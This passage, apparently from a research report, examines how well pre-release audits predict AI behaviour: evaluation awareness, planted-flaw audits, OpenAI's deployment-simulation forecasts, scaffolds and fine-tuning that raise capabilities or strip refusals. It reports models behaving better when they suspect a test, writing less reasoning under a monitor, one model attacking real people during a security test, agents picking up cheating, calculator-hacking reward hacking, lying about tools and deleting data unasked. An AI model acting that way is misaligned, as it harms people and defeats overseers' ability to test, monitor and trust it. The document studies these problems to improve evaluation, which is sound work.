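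But a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic's measure distinguishes the two, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity in each audit conversation, and an AI judge scores the awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

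The 43% score does not establish that awareness of being tested improved Mythos 5.2's behaviour in almost half the audit. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

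A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, rather than better, because it thinks nothing is at stake. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

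Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain the attacks. It also attacked frequently in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacks while wrongly believing it is in a simulation does real damage.

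Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training could have improved, or the models could be more aware of being tested. Improvement from training should carry over to real use, but some of the improvement may disappear there if it came from awareness of being tested.

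### How much the suspicion changes

One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of low or high chance of success, support at home, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated every combination ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

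The sentence lowered the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 16). Scores fell for all 20 models. The smallest fall was 5.41 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.83 to almost zero.

The models' apparent priorities also changed. With the plain prompt, the chance of success had the largest influence on the score for 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties had the largest influence for 12 of them. This shift happened mostly because other factors lost influence, though a tester might conclude that the models had started to care more about civilians. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the influence of civilian casualties had barely changed, while the chance of success and support at home counted for much less, and military casualties and economic cost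 counted for less.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found an effect of similar size on refusals. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, and put different notes before the requests. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, compared with no note.

| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
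|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The last two notes both state that someone is keeping a record, and neither mentions a test, but the one that mentions a safety team raised refusals of harmful requests by a further 4.6 points. This increase appeared in every combination of model and language. The explicit note had a larger effect in the Indian languages, at 14.4 points on average, than in English, at 10.6. A safety test that a model recognises could therefore overstate the protection that speakers of those languages get in ordinary use.

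Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, which studied what happens when models state that they are being tested. They also cite a 2025 study led by Abhay Sheshadri, which compared how readily 25 models complied with requests depending on the setting they believed they were in. Only five showed a difference of more than 1%.

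The conflict between these findings is weaker than it appears. Announcing a test of human values also strongly hints at the answer the tester wants. Chupilkin says the experiment cannot separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values", and that it does not establish that any model was faking. In a real audit, nobody announces the test, and the model can only suspect that it is being tested, so the 13-point drop is probably not a good estimate of the error in an ordinary audit. Garg and colleagues tested only mid-sized models with reasoning switched off, so their result may not hold for the strongest models.

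The findings of small effects also have limitations. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and an experiment on stated awareness doesn't measure how that unstated recognition affects behaviour. In the other experiments, even the plain prompts may have looked like tests. A question about war with five forecasts marked "low" or "high" hardly resembles a message from a head of state, and a model that already suspects a test may react less when someone confirms it.

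A more direct experiment is to suppress the model's belief that it is being tested. Researchers can weaken the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, rerun the same audit and count the additional misbehaviour. For comparison, they would also need to make an unrelated change of the same size, because any interference with a model's internal activity may make it behave oddly. The results would supply the estimate that cheema finds missing for Mythos 5.2.

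A model's belief that it is being tested also affects how much of its reasoning testers see. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Testers who rely on that reasoning to spot evaluation awareness therefore have less to read when the model is most likely to be aware of being tested.

### Side effects and bad company

Tests can also miss flaws that nobody planted or taught a model to conceal. In the warmth experiment described in the opening section, models trained to sound empathetic made more errors, but their benchmark scores stayed much the same. The errors were a side effect of a change that a company might make to please its customers, so this experiment is closer than the audits to how real flaws arise.

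The errors were also easy to detect once the researchers asked the right questions before and after the change. If an error rate rises from 10% to 20%, a few hundred relevant questions put to each version will usually reveal it, but even a million questions about something else will not. A broad set of tests is therefore worth repeating after every change of style, even one that seems unrelated to accuracy.

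Some flaws emerge only when AI agents interact. In experiments that Sumer Vaid published in November 2026, agents that rarely cheated alone picked up cheating from their teammates. A developer who tested such agents one at a time could accurately report a low rate of cheating and still release a team that cheats often. Agents that copy each other are also not statistically independent, so a thousand agents following one bad example are closer to one failure than to a thousand.

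A tester can check whether cheating spreads by putting an agent known to cheat into a team and counting how many of the others follow. This is difficult to do thoroughly because ten kinds of agent can form 2,002 different teams of five, even before anyone varies the task or the order in which the agents speak. After release, customers may also combine a developer's agents with other companies' agents that the developer has never tested.

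### From planted flaws to real ones

Missing a planted flaw shows auditors for certain that their method can miss a flaw of that kind, but finding one shows only that the method can work. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 58% of such flaws, the best rate in *AuditBench*, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

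Both calculations assume that auditors would catch real flaws as often as planted ones, but real flaws may be harder or easier to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, so flaws that develop more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model deliberately built to fool testers may be harder to detect than one that picked up the same habit by accident. Anthropic left open whether its detector for sleeper agents would work on deception that nobody had planted.

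Researchers can narrow this gap by planting more kinds of flaws in more ways, and by re-examining old audits whenever users discover a real flaw that the auditors should have caught. But a developer has no measured detection rate for the calculation when nobody has yet planted or discovered a given kind of flaw.

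## Forecasts made before release, checked against live use

Researchers can test an audit on models in which they have planted flaws. A developer can also check its methods on an ordinary model by writing down before release how often it expects the model to misbehave, then counting how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using conversations from four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. No other published study appears to compare forecasts of misbehaviour with live outcomes so directly.

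### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use. Cut each one off after a message from the user, discarding the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
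4. Add any new kinds to the list, and fix the instructions an AI grader will use to recognise each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader later found the same rate in live use. Most of the forecasts were less accurate.

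Testers using this method don't have to imagine what people will ask. The model is also unlikely to classify the simulated conversations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all standard evaluations.

### What the researchers predicted

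Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from the two weeks starting a week after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine covered deception, such as inventing search results.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine categories, the researchers fitted a line to data from only three earlier models, relating their scores on these prompts to their rates in live use, and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4.

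The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first two were that simulation would beat each of the simpler forecasts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before release. After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the comparison, both of which had favoured simulation. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

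The table shows the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if simulation were no better than the simpler forecast. Smaller values are stronger evidence that simulation forecasts better.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

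The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The corrected April forecasts did better than challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Direction and size

The most widely quoted result is that simulation correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether a problem would become more or less common, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. These figures are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases, and cover only cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models.

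Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed on those prompts, so the forecast was no change. Excluding extremism, the scores are 9 out of 10 for simulation and 7 out of 10 for challenging prompts. Some of the extremism changes were also very small in absolute terms. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000, or from roughly four flagged replies to two.

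A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast of a category's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The published GPT-5.4 figures show that reusing GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. Under the registered scoring rule, simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the first hypothesis.

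Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will show a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses the previous model's rates.

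Simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. With GPT-5.4, rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulated forecast was closer to the observed rate than the previous rate was in eight of them. It was closer in only three of the other nine categories. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
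|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have given OpenAI useful warning that the rate was about to triple, but the forecast for fabricated facts would have wrongly suggested that the rate was about to halve. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make a predicted jump hard to interpret, because the jump could be an artefact of the simulation.

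### Why the worst forecast failed

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who compared that forecast with GPT-5.2's live rate would have expected calculator hacking to become less common, but it became three times as common.

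To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own live conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. Because these openings matched real use, any remaining difference from the live rate had to come from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that behaved differently. The difference between the two simulations showed how much the change in users' conversations mattered. The total error is the product of these two errors, which can partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

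The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed.

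This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its simulator but has little control over what users ask. However, the figure of 2.5 comes from two similar models in the same product, so conversations could change much more after a major new feature. The developer also needs live conversations with the new model to separate the errors this way, so the analysis comes too late to correct the original forecast.

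Rates can change even while the model stays the same. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

### Misbehaviour nobody had listed

For the third hypothesis, an audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which Williams and colleagues describe as consistent with their prediction.

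The 0.003% threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

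On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below this threshold could still occur almost 3,000 times a day. The calculation also depends on the audit never missing a behaviour with ten examples. The evidence for this is one retrospective case, in which the researchers found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have discovered calculator hacking before release. That behaviour was relatively common, so the case is little evidence that an audit would catch subtler or rarer ones.

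### What the forecasts leave out

The main study covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software. People may behave differently in these settings, so applying the forecasts there would require further evidence.

Simulation cannot measure very rare failures, even within the traffic it covers. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, or using methods like the extreme-value forecasts described earlier. Neither would help much with a new product that people use in ways nobody used the old one.

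The simulation also stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates, but some failures become visible only when the user responds. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user's complaint, after running the macro, that all the data had gone revealed the mistake. A grader that saw only the model's reply could easily have missed it, because the request was ambiguous.

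The same AI grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome. This makes the comparison fair but can hide errors, because any failure the grader can't recognise is missing from both figures. A good match shows that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, but people still have to check separately whether the grader is right.

### Simulating agents

An agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other systems that change as it works. A developer can't safely let an unreleased agent act on the live versions, since it might cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. This model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to online services.

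A test of the simulator's realism used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. When the tool imitator had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulator, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. Both results concern the simulator's realism, and neither tests a forecast for a new agent.

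OpenAI has since come closer to such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three models released in July 2026. Before it went into wide use, OpenAI predicted from simulations that it would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that increases "of similar magnitude" later appeared in real use by OpenAI staff. However, some of the simulated tasks started from conversations with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the previous model's traffic.

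For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the simulation covered 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

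That adjustment cannot account for suspicions the model never wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, which the monitor relies on. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour, although Astra also behaved better in several tests that did not depend on its written reasoning.

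### Checks on later forecasts

A forecast is useful as evidence only if someone checks it afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts for that model and warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

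OpenAI measured how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This is a useful check on the environment, but it doesn't test whether the simulation can predict a new model's behaviour or stay accurate when users' requests change.

Outside commentary has been limited. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi welcomes the shift in emphasis from challenging prompts to ordinary traffic, arguing that most of these failures matter only if they are common in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% figure but omits the comparison with the previous model's rates. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the results, and no other developer appears to have published similar forecasts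 and outcomes.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because OpenAI's conversations are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

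*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Old conversations can also reveal some new failures. The WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although people wrote them before the behaviour existed.

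Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they hardly resemble an agent's work on a long task.

Outside testers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

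Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing program, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This suggests that both methods measure something real, but it may be general quality rather than the serious misbehaviour that Petri looks for. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. The researchers also could not compare the other companies' results with live rates, which only those companies can measure.

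## Capabilities found or added after release

Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will usually behave in its developer's product, but it cannot show what the model could do with a better prompt, different software around it or further training. People outside the company make all of these changes after a release, and together they have far more time than the testers had.

### Why a capability score is a floor

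A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because the best mix of prompting, tools and effort may be one that nobody tried. More testing of the same kind does not produce an upper bound. A random sample of real conversations with no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate, because later conversations will come from the same source, but elicitation methods have no such fixed source. After 100 ways of prompting a model have failed to get it to do something, someone may study why they failed and find one that works.

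### More from an unchanged model

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described in 2022. Before each school mathematics problem, they gave PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, eight worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Its score rose from 18% to 57%. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised the score of an OpenAI model that customers could already use from 17.7% to 78.7%. Neither team changed the model it tested. A tester who had asked only plain questions would have reported that the models could not do most of the problems.

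*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Tom Davidson and co-authors in December 2023, surveyed techniques of this kind, along with tools, scaffolds and cheap additional training. It converted each gain into the increase in training computation that would have improved the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase, and some matched more than a twentyfold one. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey probably overstates the typical gain because it relied on published results, and researchers seldom publish techniques that fail.

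Developers now train models to reason step by step, which has closed most of that gap. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation per answer. Outsiders can use some of these techniques on models already released.

### Additions around the model

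ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, now tests some models in two scaffolds. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

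| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used only the standard scaffold at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score almost 100%. The gap remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, it became the first model to reach 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*), but it scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

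OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor result to the scaffold, the software that ran the model in the test. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so the official test had underestimated a system that people were already using.

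ARC Prize replied that a uniform scaffold keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to use one for ranking models. But ruling out a dangerous ability requires the highest score that any scaffold can produce, and forbidding testers to tailor the scaffold to the model makes that score harder to find.

Someone other than a model's developer can build a scaffold for it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, completed every level using Strands' open-source software. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and if the developers worked on the public games, their software may suit those games better than unfamiliar ones. Even so, anyone can download such software and connect it to a released model.

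More computation per answer can have a similar effect. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within the leaderboard's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A tester's budget therefore affects the result, and an attacker may spend more on one target than the tester could spend on each question.

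Tools can supply knowledge that a model lacks. GeneGPT, which connects an OpenAI model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 out of 1 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44 (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). Because the models differed, the gap does not exactly measure the effect of the tools.

What a system can do also depends on how people work with it. In a 2024 randomised trial described by Lin, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases but a new workflow, in which the doctor and the AI each assessed the case independently and the AI then wrote a synthesis.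 The doctors' accuracy reached 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. Lin credits the workflow, since the kind of model had not changed. Comparing results across two trials is less reliable than comparing them within one, but the first trial alone shows that the doctors were not using most of GPT-4's ability.

Uplift studies of dangerous tasks can be wrong because of the same error. If novices with a model do little better than novices without one, the model may not help much, or the novices may not yet know how to use it. These explanations are hard to distinguish in a study done in the first weeks after a model's release.

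### Changes to the model itself

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so outsiders can do it freely only if the developer has published the weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to refuse or give the official answer on politically sensitive subjects, then published the weights. Lin reports that independent groups removed much of this censorship. Some trained the model on factual answers to the questions it had refused, and others found and removed the parameters most associated with censorship. R1 already contained most of the suppressed facts, and the altered models largely kept their other abilities. The same methods can remove refusals that a developer added for safety, so a test of the released version shows little about what an altered copy will do.

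Further training can also add skills, or restore ability that a model was deliberately withholding in tests. But some reported gains come from comparison with a badly chosen baseline. In November 2026, researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of the weights in a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its score on a 500-question mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the unedited model had been repeating itself on 93% of the problems until it ran out of space. The unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long-form reasoning switched off, which is the default, so most of the apparent sixfold gain could be had without any edits. On a small Google model that seldom loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

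The Qwen case shows that using past gains to estimate future ones can mislead. If the first measurement was poor, later work will seem to have added an ability that the model already had. Whether the ability is new matters little for the release decision, because users get it either way.

### Do abilities appear without warning?

If scores rise gradually after release, a model with a very low score might stay safe for a while. A dispute about "emergent abilities" bears on whether they do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

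Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10:

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
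|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, their scores on a task can rise steadily when nearly correct answers earn partial credit, yet stay near zero and then rise sharply when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic problems, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

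This explains many of the jumps, but they can still do harm. A program for breaking into a computer is useless to an attacker if it is only 90% correct. A quantity that changes more smoothly may give developers advance warning, but only if they have chosen the right one and measured it on earlier models.

Research since then suggests that such a quantity is often hard to find. Schaeffer and other colleagues later examined multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, so a forecaster has to predict how all of them will change. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale. Only 39% of the cases followed a predictable trend, and small changes to the experiment could alter the pattern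 completely. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs divided into successes and failures, with few in between, and the share of successes changed gradually with scale. On such tasks, a developer could forecast the odds that an ability would appear, but not whether a particular model would have it.

On the ARC-AGI-3 game benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even once they could finish the games, but it saw a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. In the adapted scaffold, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. These were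 new models, so the jump does not show that a released model can improve as abruptly by itself.

A model that fails a long task in testing may succeed after release if it becomes slightly more reliable at each step. Suppose a hacking task takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each one with 95% reliability. It will finish 0.6% of the time. In 50 attempts, a tester has about a 74% chance of seeing no success and may well report that the model cannot do the task. If a better scaffold then raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the agent will finish 37% of the time. A tester who had recorded how far each attempt got would have seen that the model was close to succeeding.

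### Uses that nobody can list

All these predictions concern an ability that someone has already named. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, has long argued that for some processes nobody can list the possibilities in advance. His standard example, in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), is a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and its other uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order. Kauffman concludes that no procedure could list them all, and that the parts of organisms constantly gain new uses of this kind as they evolve. An earlier paper, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), argues that nobody can therefore write equations for the course of evolution, since the variables that will matter do not exist yet.

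He calls such possibilities "unprestatable". A throw of dice is only unpredictable, because everyone knows the possible results beforehand. In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) apply the distinction to current AI systems and argue that these systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. They think this limits what such systems can do, because truly new things arise only where the possibilities themselves change unpredictably.

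This view is more reassuring about AI than Kauffman's other work might suggest, but it covers only what the systems produce, not what people do with them. Roli and colleagues count some human artistic work as unprestatable, meaning that it could not have been specified in advance, and a person working with a language model can put its output to a use that was absent from the model's training data and unknown to its developer. The tester's list of dangerous uses could then be incomplete even if the model itself never did anything truly new.

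Kauffman's argument that uses cannot be listed has a weakness, because a computer could print every possible English sentence in order of length and would eventually print every use that anyone can describe in a sentence. But the printout would not show which sentences describe something that works, or which of those will ever matter.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) makes a similar distinction precise. A description of a physical system usually ignores most of the detail, so it groups together exact states that it treats as the same. The paper distinguishes whether someone can specify in advance a vocabulary that covers every description the theory might need from whether anyone can determine which parts of that vocabulary will become relevant. Palessandro constructs an infinite system for which the vocabulary is complete and known, yet no algorithm can decide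 for every variable whether it will ever matter, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

In principle, both difficulties disappear in a finite system. Four states can be sorted into groups in only 15 ways, which a computer could list, but the number rises to 115,975 for ten states. Palessandro accepts that finite systems may be impossible to survey in practice. Because a language model with a maximum input and output length is finite, the strict result does not apply to it, but testers still have to choose which few of its possible uses to examine.

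### Allowing for what testers have not found

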